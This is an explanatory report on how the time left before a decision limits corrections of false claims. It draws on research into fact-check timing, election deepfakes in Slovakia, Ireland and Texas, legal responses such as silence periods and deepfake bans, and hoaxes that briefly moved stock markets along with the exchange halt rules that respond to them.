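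All three experiments found that hurry makes people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The evidence is mixed on whether it also makes them readier to believe headlines in general. In the last two experiments, people accepted more false headlines and just as many true ones, which suggests they became somewhat more credulous, an effect Sultan and colleagues did not detect. The dot pattern might explain the difference in one case, and the time limit on reading rather than answering might explain it in the other.

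These experiments don't translate directly to a demand to pay within the hour. An hour is plenty of time to think, but the person may be frightened and have a lot to lose, and the experiments tested neither condition. Extra thinking also has limited value without new evidence. Even with no time limit, participants in Sultan and colleagues' study got more than a quarter of the headlines wrong.

### What a correction achieves once it arrives

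To measure the effect of notes on X, Slaughter and colleagues compared each post that received one with a weighted average of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Once a note was visible, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than expected. Over the post's whole life, including the time before the note, the reductions were only 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views. Using other methods, Renault and colleagues estimated the overall reduction in reposts at about 16%, and Chuai and colleagues at 15.3%.

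The faster notes did far better:

| Time from post to note | Reduction in reposts after the note | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get fast notes may differ from posts that get slow ones, so speeding up a particular note might not have exactly these effects. In the slowest group, posts gained 13.6% more views than expected after the note. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that a late note may draw attention to a stale post.

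People also have to remember a correction until they decide. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,683 people in total. Participants rated 36 headlines, half of them false. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it and some just after it, while a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

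Compared with no tags, tags that came after the headline reduced mistakes by 25.3%, and tags alongside it reduced them by 8.6%. Tags that came first increased mistakes by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues think that a tag after the headline is easier to remember because it works like feedback on an answer.

The "after" tags appeared seconds after the headlines, so this result doesn't support delaying a correction. Much of the advantage of tagging afterwards also came from true headlines. For false headlines, tags shown afterwards and tags shown alongside worked about equally well, and tags shown beforehand had no significant effect.

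Corrected beliefs can return because people remember both the claim and the correction, and the correction fades. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes this as a sleeper effect, in which the claim regains its influence as its link to the warning weakens. This matters little if the vote is tomorrow, but a correction made a month before the vote probably needs repeating.

Corrections work better when they explain what really happened. According to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, people often prefer a complete but false account to a true one with a gap. But filling the gap can take much longer than refuting the claim, as it has with the Morey letter. When the margin is small, it makes sense to publish the refutation as soon as the evidence is good enough and leave the explanation for later.

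### A short procedure

1. Write down the exact claim that the decision depends on, and the moment when the act becomes hard to undo. If the person making the claim also set the deadline, find out what would really happen if it passed.
2. Estimate V and C from similar cases, using a slow case as well as the median. A plan based on the median delay will fail about half the time. In Laprevotte's comparison, a tenth of the notes took X more than 35.6 hours to publish.
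3. Calculate M for each group of people deciding. Suppose that a false post appears at 8 p.m. on the eve of a vote, and that polls are open from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. With a delay of 15.3 hours, M is −4.3 hours for the first voters and +10.7 hours for the last. With a delay of 35.6 hours, it is negative for everyone.
4. If M is positive even in the slow case, check the claim and send the correction to the places where the claim is spreading. Use the exposure formula to estimate how many people will have seen the claim first.
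5. If M is negative, stop trying to win by checking. If you control the act, put a hold on it. If the act has to go ahead, choose a version that you can reverse, and let the check continue so that you know whether to reverse it.
6. If you can do neither, the remaining option is a prior warning, which has to go out before the claim does. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* gives two reasons for considering one: fact-checks rarely reach everyone who saw the original claim, and it is hard to get people to believe them. The weak results for tags shown before a headline suggest that the warning should explain the expected trick, since a bare "false" label may do little. For a fixed deadline, you can work out the margin weeks ahead, while there is still time to prepare one.

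## Protecting an election in its last days

Officials can't postpone polling day. If there isn't time to check a claim before the vote, they have to warn voters in advance, spread corrections faster or restrict what people may publish. Recent cases in Slovakia, Ireland and Texas left defenders with very different amounts of time.

### Slovakia, 2023

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake audio clip appeared in which the pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, report that both quickly denied it. The clip spread anyway, apparently with help from Telegram channels that supported Šimečka's main rival, Robert Fico, whose party won the election. Other prominent politicians shared it too. The clip came out during Slovakia's silence period,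 when the law bars the media from discussing election developments.

D was about 48 hours, and the denials came early in that period. But they were made by the two people accused, so they were no more conclusive than Garfield's first denial of the Morey letter. Any stronger evidence had to reach voters while the newspapers and broadcasters that would normally carry it were under orders to stay quiet.

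### Ireland, 2025

Ireland elected a president on Friday 24 October 2025. Shortly before the vote, a deepfake video imitating a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights* dates the video to the Tuesday of that week. According to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), it stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares.

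Meta took the deepfake down on the Wednesday, at least 31 hours before polls opened at 7 a.m. on Friday. The Irish Times credits an enquiry from another newspaper, while the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* credits the Electoral Commission. That other newspaper and the commission may both have complained.

This claim was also much easier to refute than the Slovak one. Connolly knew better than anyone whether she was still a candidate, so her denial settled the matter. Šimečka's denial could not do the same, because a guilty person would also have denied the accusation.

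### Texas, 2026

Texas opened early voting on 19 October 2026, 15 days before election day. In Dallas County alone, 76,069 people voted that day, according to Freemon (2026), in *Dallas County sees record turnout for first day of 2026 early voting*. The next morning, an account on X posted videos in which a man posing as a former pupil of James Talarico, a former teacher running for Senate as a Democrat, accused him of sexual assault. The post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, puts it at 10:10 a.m. in Texas.

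Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports a phone call the following day with the real former pupil, who said that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. An archived copy shows that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had its own debunk online by 1:45 p.m. on 21 October, at most 27.6 hours after the post. The check was quick partly because the forgers had used the name of a real person who could be reached by phone, and an invented accuser would have been harder to disprove.

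Early voting gives every voter a separate decision point, so the time margin has to be worked out separately too:

| When the person voted | D, from the post to the vote | Margin after 27.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Already voted | The video could not affect the vote |
| 20 October, 4 p.m. | 5.8 hours | −21.8 hours |
| 21 October, 4 p.m. | 29.8 hours | +2.2 hours |
| 30 October, 4 p.m. | 10.2 days | +9.1 days |
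| 3 November, 7 a.m. | 13.9 days | +12.8 days |

These margins make the defenders' response look better than it was, because they count the debunk as arriving when it went online rather than when a particular voter saw it. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that X removed the original posts but that copies, some with hundreds of shares, were still online on 27 October.

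Texans cast 4.5 million ballots in the first seven days of early voting, or roughly 640,000 a day (Leggio and Keemahill, 2026, *In first week of early voting, 4.5 million Texans cast a ballot*). About one day of voting passed between the video and the debunk, so perhaps 600,000 people voted in that time, though most of them had probably never seen the video.

Early voting limits what a last-minute lie can do. DeGuzman (2026), in *More than 7.4 million Texans voted early in 2026 election*, reports that 39% of voters voted early. A fake released on the eve of election day would have come too late to influence them. One released on the first morning of early voting could reach nearly everyone before they voted, but people would then have two weeks to scrutinize it. However, early voters can't take account of true news that breaks late.

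### Did the fakes change the results?

De Nadal and Jančárik think the commentators who called the Slovak election the first swung by deepfakes ignored most of what happened. Fico's message would have found an audience without the clip, because pro-Russian campaigns had tried to influence Slovak opinion for more than a decade, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and many were tired of supporting Ukraine.

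Šimečka led in the exit polls and then lost the election. This gap is evidence of bad polling, though people who blame the clip often cite it in support of their view. Exit polls question people who have just voted, so any votes the clip changed should already have shown up in them. De Nadal and Jančárik argue that Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

Fico's party won about 23% of the vote and Šimečka's about 18%. To decide which party came first, the clip would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters from Šimečka's party to Fico's, or persuade twice as many of Šimečka's supporters to stay at home. That would be a very large effect for one recording, but nobody can rule it out from the vote totals.

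In Ireland, Connolly won with about 63% of first-preference votes, nearly half a million more votes than her rival. Even if each of the 30,000 Facebook views had lost her a vote, she would still have won easily. Talarico also won. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reports that he is the first Democrat Texas has elected to the Senate since 1988. But a victory doesn't show that a fake had no effect, since he might have won by more without it.

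View counts are a poor measure of a post's effect. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) cites more than 1.3 million views for one of the Talarico posts. It also reports that a different Russian network inflates its view counts, with posts that reach 200,000 views within an hour and then stop gaining them. The count for the Talarico post also doesn't show how many viewers lived in Texas.

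Proving that a fake changed a result requires knowing who saw it before voting and how they would have voted otherwise. Ballots are secret, and an effect of half a percentage point, enough to decide a close race, is far too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. Comparing places where the fake spread with places where it didn't doesn't solve the problem, because a fake spreads most among people who already dislike its target. Officials therefore have to choose defences without knowing how many votes they will save.

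### Warning voters in advance

Prebunking, which warns people about a false claim before it appears, is the only defence that doesn't depend on having time to respond. *Prebunking Elections Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings written with the help of a language model on 4,293 registered US voters. The warnings reduced belief in specific election myths for at least a week. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) found that explaining election security in advance also raised confidence in elections in the United States and Brazil.

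These trials dealt with familiar rumours about fraud, which officials can answer before anyone repeats them. Nobody can refute an accusation against a candidate before hearing it, but officials can describe the method in advance. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the Texas videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that had used the same fabrication against the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz in October 2024. In September 2026, officials could have warned voters to expect a video of a supposed former pupil accusing a Democrat who used to teach.

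Such a warning would have made voters more likely to dismiss a true accusation if a real former pupil had come forward that October. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of games that teach people to spot fake news, and found that players had mostly become more inclined to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true from false. The warning should therefore tell people how to check an accusation, for example by waiting until a reporter has spoken to the accuser.

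### Agreeing who will speak

When a fake appears, voters need to know whose denial to trust. In October 2024, a video seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. The county's election board was able to call it fake the same day because staff could see that the envelope and other materials were not the ones they used. The board also had no candidate in the race, which gave voters a reason to trust its denial. Federal agencies attributed the video to Russia the next day.

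It's best to settle in advance who will speak and where. They should use a channel that voters already know and a forger can't easily take over, such as the election authority's own website, with broadcasters ready to repeat its statements. The Connolly video imitated the look of RTÉ, so a similar-looking clip in reply would have been weak evidence. A notice on RTÉ's own site would have let anyone check the video through a separate channel.

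Officials may still hesitate to speak, because a warning can look like interference. In Canada, a panel of five senior civil servants decides whether to alert the public to threats to a free and fair election. The panel made no announcement during the 2019 or 2021 elections, although a public inquiry later examined foreign interference in both. A high threshold for warnings protects the panel's reputation for neutrality, but it also means that the panel does not respond to smaller lies.

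In the Texas case, part of the public confirmation came from two members of Congress, who described a classified intelligence report on Russian interference to the news site Politico, according to Meduza. Because both were Democrats, like the target of the video, sceptical Republicans had a reason to discount what they said. The US cybersecurity agency, which had publicly identified Russian fakes in earlier elections, didn't respond to the Associated Press.

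### Three-hour alerts

Fact-checks usually take days and crowd-written notes take many hours, so the UK Electoral Commission is trying to speed up the earlier step of noticing the fake. Ball (2026) describes the plan in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. AI scans social media as people post, staff review what it flags, and the commission tells the candidate or party concerned, ideally within three hours of the fake's first appearance.

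In a pilot during the local elections of May 2026, the commission used AI to analyse about three million posts. The AI flagged 147, and staff judged ten of those seriously misleading and referred them to the platforms or the police. Reviewers discarded the other 93%, but 147 posts is a manageable number to review. The figures don't show how many misleading posts the AI missed, which matters more here than false alarms. The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said that the posts it found had had little effect.

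Rangarajan chose three hours because he thinks a fake takes about that long to go viral. Researchers measured a half-life of 5.75 hours for reposts on X, which means 30% of reposts would already have happened after three hours. An alert doesn't correct the fake, so if the candidate needs two more hours to publish a convincing reply, the share rises to 45%. That is still much lower than the 84% of reposts that happen before a typical first note on X.

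An alert helps most when the victim hasn't noticed the fake. It would have done little for Šimečka, who knew about the clip but could not get his answer heard. The commission also doesn't want to judge rival campaign claims. It is most concerned with fakes that could undermine the running of the election, such as the Connolly video. It can also refute these fakes with the most authority.

### Deadlines for platforms

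Some countries make platforms remove false material within hours. In 2022, Brazil's electoral court adopted a rule that imposed hourly fines on platforms that didn't comply with a removal order within two hours. Starting on the eve of the vote, they had one hour. In February 2026, India cut its deadline for obeying official removal orders from 36 hours to three.

The deadline for removing a post starts when the platform receives the order, after somebody has found the post and decided that it is unlawful. If that takes a day, the post can stay up for 27 hours even with a three-hour deadline. Heavy fines can also push platforms to remove anything an official objects to, because they have no time to examine the order and nothing to gain by refusing.

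Without binding deadlines, platforms may leave posts up. Researchers reported 85 posts as disinformation during the Irish presidential election, and platforms acted against only 13 of them, according to The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026). Removing a post doesn't remove its copies, which is why the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission compared the task to whack-a-mole in RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. Removing the whole account can do more. Meta removed the account behind the Connolly video, and that account had also posted false news about spoilt votes, according to RTÉ's *Meta removes AI videos spreading Áras election misinformation*.

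### Silence periods

A silence period bans campaigning, or media coverage of it, for the last day or two before a vote. It is meant to give voters time to think and to prevent last-minute claims that rivals have no time to answer. It works against lies only if the people spreading them obey it. In Slovakia, journalists obeyed the ban while anonymous accounts kept sharing the clip.

In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the US Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that made it a crime for a newspaper to urge people to vote a particular way on election day. The state had defended the law as protection against last-minute charges that nobody would have time to answer. The court found that the law did the opposite, because people could make any charge until the end of the previous day, and it was then a crime to answer on election day, the only day when an answer could still help.

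France's experience with a pre-election silence period was more favourable. On the Friday evening before the presidential run-off of May 2017, somebody published thousands of emails stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, with forgeries mixed in. The campaign issued a statement minutes before the silence period began at midnight, and the electoral commission asked the media not to report the contents. Mainstream outlets mostly complied, and Macron won by a wide margin. The silence suited Macron because he had already replied and because the leak was too large for anyone to check over a weekend. If the emails had revealed a real crime, voters would have learned of it too late.

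A country that wants to keep its silence period could make an exception for statements about whether a recording is genuine. Šimečka and the journalist could then have presented their evidence on the evening news, while the ban on ordinary campaigning stayed in place. Candidates would test the limits of the exception, so it would help to let the election authority or a broadcaster deliver the correction. Ireland's media regulator went further in 2024 and dropped the moratorium on broadcast election coverage.

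### Bans on deepfakes

Other laws target the fake itself, and they differ mainly in how long before the vote they apply:

| Place | Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The electoral court bans deepfakes in campaign material, and a candidate who uses them can lose the candidacy or the office | The whole campaign |
| South Korea | A ban on deepfakes made for campaigning, even labelled ones, with up to seven years in prison | The last 90 days |
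| India | The Election Commission tells parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning of them | During campaigns |
| Texas | A crime to make and distribute a deceptive deepfake video in order to harm a candidate or influence the result | The last 30 days |
| Minnesota | A ban on deepfakes made to harm a candidate or influence the result | From the start of absentee voting, and for 90 days before a party's nominating convention |

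Minnesota's rule fits early voting best, because the protection starts when the first person can vote. A 30-day window also covered early voting in Texas, but the ban did not prevent the Talarico video, which appeared 14 days before election day. Prosecutors in Texas can do little about a Russian operation, and Rangarajan makes the same point about the UK, where tracing a culprit takes weeks or months, if it is possible at all. Criminal bans mainly restrain domestic campaigns, which can be identified and have something to lose. The Texas law also covers only video, so it would not apply to an audio clip like the Slovak one.

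In the United States, such laws also have to survive challenges on free-speech grounds. California passed two in 2024. One banned deceptive election deepfakes for 120 days before a vote, and the other required large platforms to block or label them. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with a cloned voice, sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first law because it violated free speech and the second because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

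American courts usually hold that the remedy for false speech is more speech. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the best-known statement of this idea in his 1927 opinion in *Whitney v. California*, but he limited it to cases where there is "time to expose through discussion the falsehood and fallacies". A fake released too late to be exposed before the vote doesn't meet that condition, which is the best legal argument for a narrow ban close to the vote.

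The best argument against a law banning false campaign statements is that there may be too little time to enforce it as well. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law, partly because the state might not rule on a complaint before the election. In the meantime, an opponent could time a complaint to do the same damage as a late scandal and force the speaker to spend the last days of the campaign on a legal defence.

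Courts in other countries have allowed more. Brazil's Supreme Court, for example, upheld the electoral court's power to order content removed. But in 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an Indian rule that would have let a government unit decide which statements about the government's own business were false. The two cases differ in who decides. Brazil's electoral court is at least formally independent of the candidates, while the Indian unit would have answered to one side, the government.

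### The laptop reports

On 14 October 2020, 20 days before the US presidential election, the New York Post published emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Suspicion was reasonable because the copy of the hard drive had come from Rudy Giuliani, a lawyer for Biden's opponent, and Russian hackers had leaked stolen emails before the 2016 election. Twitter blocked links to the story under its policy on hacked material and locked the Post's account. Facebook showed the story to fewer people while it waited for fact-checkers.

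Five days later, 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter saying the story had the marks of a Russian operation, but that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. None has emerged since. In 2022, two security experts examined a copy of the drive for the Washington Post and authenticated about 22,000 emails, but could not verify most of the data. Federal prosecutors used the laptop itself as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024.

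The emails' authenticity doesn't prove everything that people inferred from them about Joe Biden. But in the weeks when voters were deciding how to vote, the platforms had restricted a report based at least partly on real documents.

A short delay was defensible under the rule for holds. A reasonable person could have put the chance of a foreign forgery quite high that morning, and a day's delay with 20 days left would have done little harm. Twitter and Facebook made the mistake of imposing holds without a check that could end them. Twitter let people share the link again within about two days, but it kept the Post's account locked until 30 October because the newspaper refused to delete its tweets. Facebook's fact-checkers never published a verdict. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later called the blocking a mistake, and Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Facebook shouldn't have demoted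 the story.

A platform that wants to hold a late story should publish the exact question it is trying to answer, when the hold will end, and what it will do if it has no answer by then. Close to a vote, the safest default in that case is to release the story with a note of what remains unverified. Labeling the Post's story from the start would probably have been better than blocking it. A label leaves voters free to read the story, and a mistaken label is easier to correct than a mistaken block, which can lose the story weeks of readers. Blocking may also fail to limit a story's reach, since the dispute over the Post's story drew more attention to it.

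### Real recordings called fake

Now that people know about deepfakes, someone caught on a real recording can claim that AI made it. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd in a photograph of her arrival at Detroit airport. The claim was quickly disproved because thousands of people had been there and news agencies had their own pictures and video. It would be much harder to prove that a recording of a private conversation with one witness was real.

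*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether such denials work, in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, sometimes followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. But the data were collected between 2020 and 2022, before convincing fake video became cheap, so video evidence may be less effective against false denials now.

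Correction systems can wrongly label real footage fake even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In September 2026, a crowd-written note on X called a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising California politicians fake. Lead Stories ran the original recording, from summer 2025, through six detection tools, and all six classified it as real (*Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake*, 2026). News outlets had also covered his remarks. Chatbots are a poor substitute for such checks. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which most chatbots could not identify AI-generated media, even when they had made it themselves.

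A denial is also a claim, with its own V and deadline. A candidate who calls a real recording fake on the eve of the vote needs the doubt to last only until the polls close. Reporters can ask the candidate for something checkable, such as where they were at the time or a fuller recording of the same event. They can also ask the source for the original file and look for other people who were present. In Texas, the strongest evidence came from the man the video impersonated, who had no campaign to protect. A detector's score is weaker evidence, especially for a noisy clip that has passed through several apps.

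If none of this produces an answer in time, it is honest to report that nobody has established whether the recording is genuine. Calling it fake on the basis of the candidate's denial would reward politicians who lie about genuine recordings.

### After the vote

If the correction comes too late, a court may be able to annul the result. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The government then declassified intelligence documents describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for him and signs of undeclared funding. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting.

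Romania's annulment discarded more than nine million votes. The country didn't elect a president until May 2025, and the outgoing president stayed in office past the end of his term, until he resigned in February. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which convinced many of his supporters that the state had stolen the first one. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, said that annulment should be a last resort, for violations serious enough that they may have affected the outcome. It added that a court should not rely on classified intelligence alone, because the public can't examine it.

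Few late fakes could meet that standard, because it is hard to prove that one changed the outcome. A court can avoid this problem if the law punishes the winner's own conduct. In the British general election of 2010, Phil Woolas held his seat by 103 votes after issuing leaflets with false claims about an opponent's links to extremists. An election court voided the result that November without needing proof that the leaflets had changed the outcome, because the law forbade candidates to make false statements about a rival's character unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them. His constituency voted again in January 2011, eight months after the first election, and his party kept the seat with a different candidate.

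That law depends on tying the lie to the candidate who benefited from it. If courts instead annulled any election in which a fake had spread widely, a side that expected to lose would have a reason to release one.

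## Responding to false news in a trading market

Shares trade throughout the day, unlike an election with its single polling day, and each trade is a separate decision point. The seller gets the price at that moment, and a correction five minutes later doesn't change it. Some traders are programs that react to headlines within seconds, faster than any person could check them.

The closing price matters even to people who didn't trade. US mutual funds generally use it to value investors' stakes, so it affects the price at which people join or leave a fund that day. Many options and other contracts also pay out according to a closing price.

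### A denial ten minutes after the close

Suppose a fund has ordered its broker to sell 100,000 shares at the closing price. The shares trade at $100, so the holding is worth $10 million. At 3:57 p.m. a rumour spreads that the company faces a fraud investigation, and the shares close at $96 at 4 p.m. The company disproves the rumour at 4:10 p.m., and the shares open at $100 the next morning.

The fund received $9.6 million and lost $400,000 to whoever bought the shares. D was 3 minutes and V + C was 13 minutes, so M was −10 minutes. Even if the fund's manager had doubted the rumour, it might have been too late to cancel the order, because exchanges stop accepting cancellations of closing orders some minutes before the close.

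If a second fund, worth $200 million, kept $10 million of the same shares, the closing price would make the whole fund look 0.2% less valuable than it is. An investor who withdrew $50,000 that evening would get $49,900, and the missing $100 would stay with the other investors.

A ten-minute hold would have prevented both losses, but a 4% fall is too small to trigger one under current US rules. The first fund could have limited its loss from the rumour to $40,000 by selling gradually through the day and leaving only a tenth of its shares for the close.

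### Four false reports

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, a hacker tweeted from the Associated Press's account that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. Price charts in the blog post *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)* show futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, starting to fall about two minutes later. They lost 16 points, or roughly 1%, and recovered fully within six minutes of the tweet. The agency denied the report at 1:12 p.m., according to AP (2013). KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the dip briefly erased $136.5 billion of market value.

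Traders could have checked the false tweet in seconds, because the message never appeared on AP's news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out. Scientific American, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the crash to programs that scan news feeds and treated the tweet as real news. Many analysts agreed, but R&D World cautions that nobody knows exactly what caused it.

Shares in the French construction company Vinci fell for longer on 22 November 2016. At 16:05 the news agency Bloomberg received a forged press release saying that Vinci had found serious accounting irregularities and dismissed its finance director. Bloomberg began sending alerts at 16:06:04, and the shares fell 18.28%, according to the French markets regulator, the AMF. Business Insider's *A hoax press release crashed shares* reports that Vinci issued a denial 24 minutes after the fake release. The price rebounded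 quickly, but the shares closed more than 4% down.

On 7 April 2025 the false news was good. US shares had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News interviewer asked his economic adviser Kevin Hassett about a 90-day pause, and Gold and Stelter, in *How actual ‘fake news’ caused a market whiplash*, suggest that the false report grew out of that exchange. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* traces what followed:

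- Between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., the S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion in value. It had opened 4.7% down and was now 3.4% up.
- By 10:13 a.m., an anonymous X account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection with the news agency, had posted that Hassett said Trump was considering a pause.
- By 10:41 a.m., after a White House denial, the index had lost $2.5 trillion. It closed 0.2% down.

The rally seems to have begun before the best-known post. According to Poynter, CNBC later said it had aired the claim while "chasing the news of the market moves", and Reuters then published a story based on CNBC's headline. So a price rise that may have started with a misunderstanding led journalists to repeat it, which pushed prices up further. AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) also describes an apparent misreading of Hassett's remarks, and there is no sign of a planned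 hoax. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose 9.5%.

On 10 March 2026, when war with Iran had stopped most oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright posted on X that the navy had escorted a tanker through it. *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an oil fund lost $84 million of its market value in ten minutes. The post, which looks like a mistake, disappeared within minutes, and the White House said that no escort had taken place. At 1:40 p.m. US crude was still 14% below the previous day's settlement price, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). Part of that fall had other causes, since Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) says that the post extended a decline already under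 way.

Wright's department blamed an incorrect video caption, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A trader who checked whether the account was genuine would have found that it was, so the useful check was to ask the navy.

All four reports were quick to disprove because somebody could answer a narrow question with authority. Vinci only had to establish that it hadn't issued the release. If a critic claims that a company's published accounts are false, the company may need an outside audit to settle the matter. CU Boulder (2025) describes a false report of that kind from 2018, which said the property company Farmland Partners had fabricated most of its earnings. Farmland's shares fell more than 40% in a day.

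### False news aimed at a close

In November 2023 Jonathan Larmore, a former property executive, tried to push up a share price with false news before a market deadline. He bought options that would pay off only if shares in WeWork, an office-rental company near bankruptcy, rose sharply by 4 p.m. on Friday 3 November. He then wrote a press release in which a sham investment firm offered to buy WeWork shares at more than eight times their price.

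According to *Florida Man Arrested For $77 Million Tender Offer Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Larmore misjudged how long it would take to format and publish the release, which came out at 5:12 p.m. The shares rose more than 70% in about a minute and more than 150% within twenty, but most of his options had expired worthless an hour earlier. People who bought that evening held shares in a company that filed for bankruptcy on Monday.

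Clear cases of this kind seem to be uncommon, although a successful one might look like an ordinary rumour. A liar also has little need to wait for the market's close. Someone who has bet against a share can release fake news at any time of day and exit the bet minutes later, while the price is still down. The close matters mainly to people holding contracts that depend on the closing price.

A trader can also distort a closing price without lying about the company, by placing large orders in the last minutes of trading. Spoofing, which works at any time of day, means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others see demand that isn't there. In August 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused a Nevada man of making about $1.1 million this way over four years (SEC, 2026). Fact-checkers can't help with either method, so exchanges and regulators have to find them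 in the record of orders.

### The news desk and the company

The best time to stop a fake press release is before a news agency repeats it. Bloomberg's journalists published the Vinci alerts in about a minute without checking anything. The AMF thought they should have been more careful because the release contained errors, arrived during trading hours and was obviously going to crash the shares. It fined Bloomberg €5 million, which an appeal court cut to €3 million in 2021. Bloomberg argued that its journalists were victims of a sophisticated hoax, according to Global Construction Review, and appealed again.

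The AMF separately recommends that journalists check the sender's domain name and confirm releases with the distributors that companies officially use. Neither check relies on the claims in the message. Reuters had no such independent check on the tariff story in April 2025, because it took the story from CNBC.

A news desk that spends three minutes checking may lose readers to a rival that doesn't. The fine gives every desk a reason to accept that delay. Publishing at once with the word "unconfirmed" works less well in a market than in an election, because a trading program may react to the company's name and the words "accounting irregularities" and ignore the caveat.

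If a false report is published, the company has to deny it. The Associated Press took five minutes to do so, and Vinci took 24. To shorten the delay, the AMF tells companies to keep a draft denial, a list of the people who can approve it, and contacts at the regulator and the exchange. It also tells them to watch for web addresses that resemble their own, which might have helped Vinci, since the hoaxers had built a copy of its website.

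The AMF also wants companies to publish outside trading hours where they can, which gives investors time to read the news before they trade. If a company reliably follows this rule, a mid-afternoon release becomes more suspicious.

### Halts and price limits

The exchange that lists a company's shares can halt trading for as long as it takes to check the news, but someone has to notice the problem first. When a Scottish trader posted false fraud allegations about the technology company Audience, its shares fell 28% before Nasdaq halted trading, according to IR Impact's *SEC charges Scottish trader over false tweets*.

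Automatic limits react faster. The LULD Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges, compares the price of individual US shares during the day with their average over the previous five minutes. If the best available price reaches the limit and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes, and the exchange can extend the pause by another five. NYSE's *MWCB FAQ* describes separate halts for the whole market. The table gives the levels for shares priced above $3.

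| What the limit covers | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in large US companies, until 3:35 p.m. | 5% from the five-minute average | Five-minute pause |
| The same shares, in the last 25 minutes | 10% from the five-minute average | The same, but a share that is still paused in the last ten minutes doesn't reopen before the close |
| Most other US shares, all day | 10% from the five-minute average | The same as for large companies |
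| The whole US market, until 3:25 p.m. | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% from the previous close | Halt of at least 15 minutes |
| The whole US market, at any time | S&P 500 down 20% from the previous close | Trading stops for the day |

Most of the false reports above would not have triggered the market-wide halts. The 2013 tweet moved the index by only about 1%. The tariff rumour raised it by eight percentage points, but only falls trigger these halts.

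Limits on single shares can also fail to stop a steady decline, because the five-minute average falls along with the price. A share that loses 1% a minute is 18% down after 20 minutes, about as far as Vinci fell. But if trades are evenly spread, it is never more than about 2.5% below its five-minute average. The official average updates only when it has moved by at least 1%, but even with that delay the gap stays under 5%.

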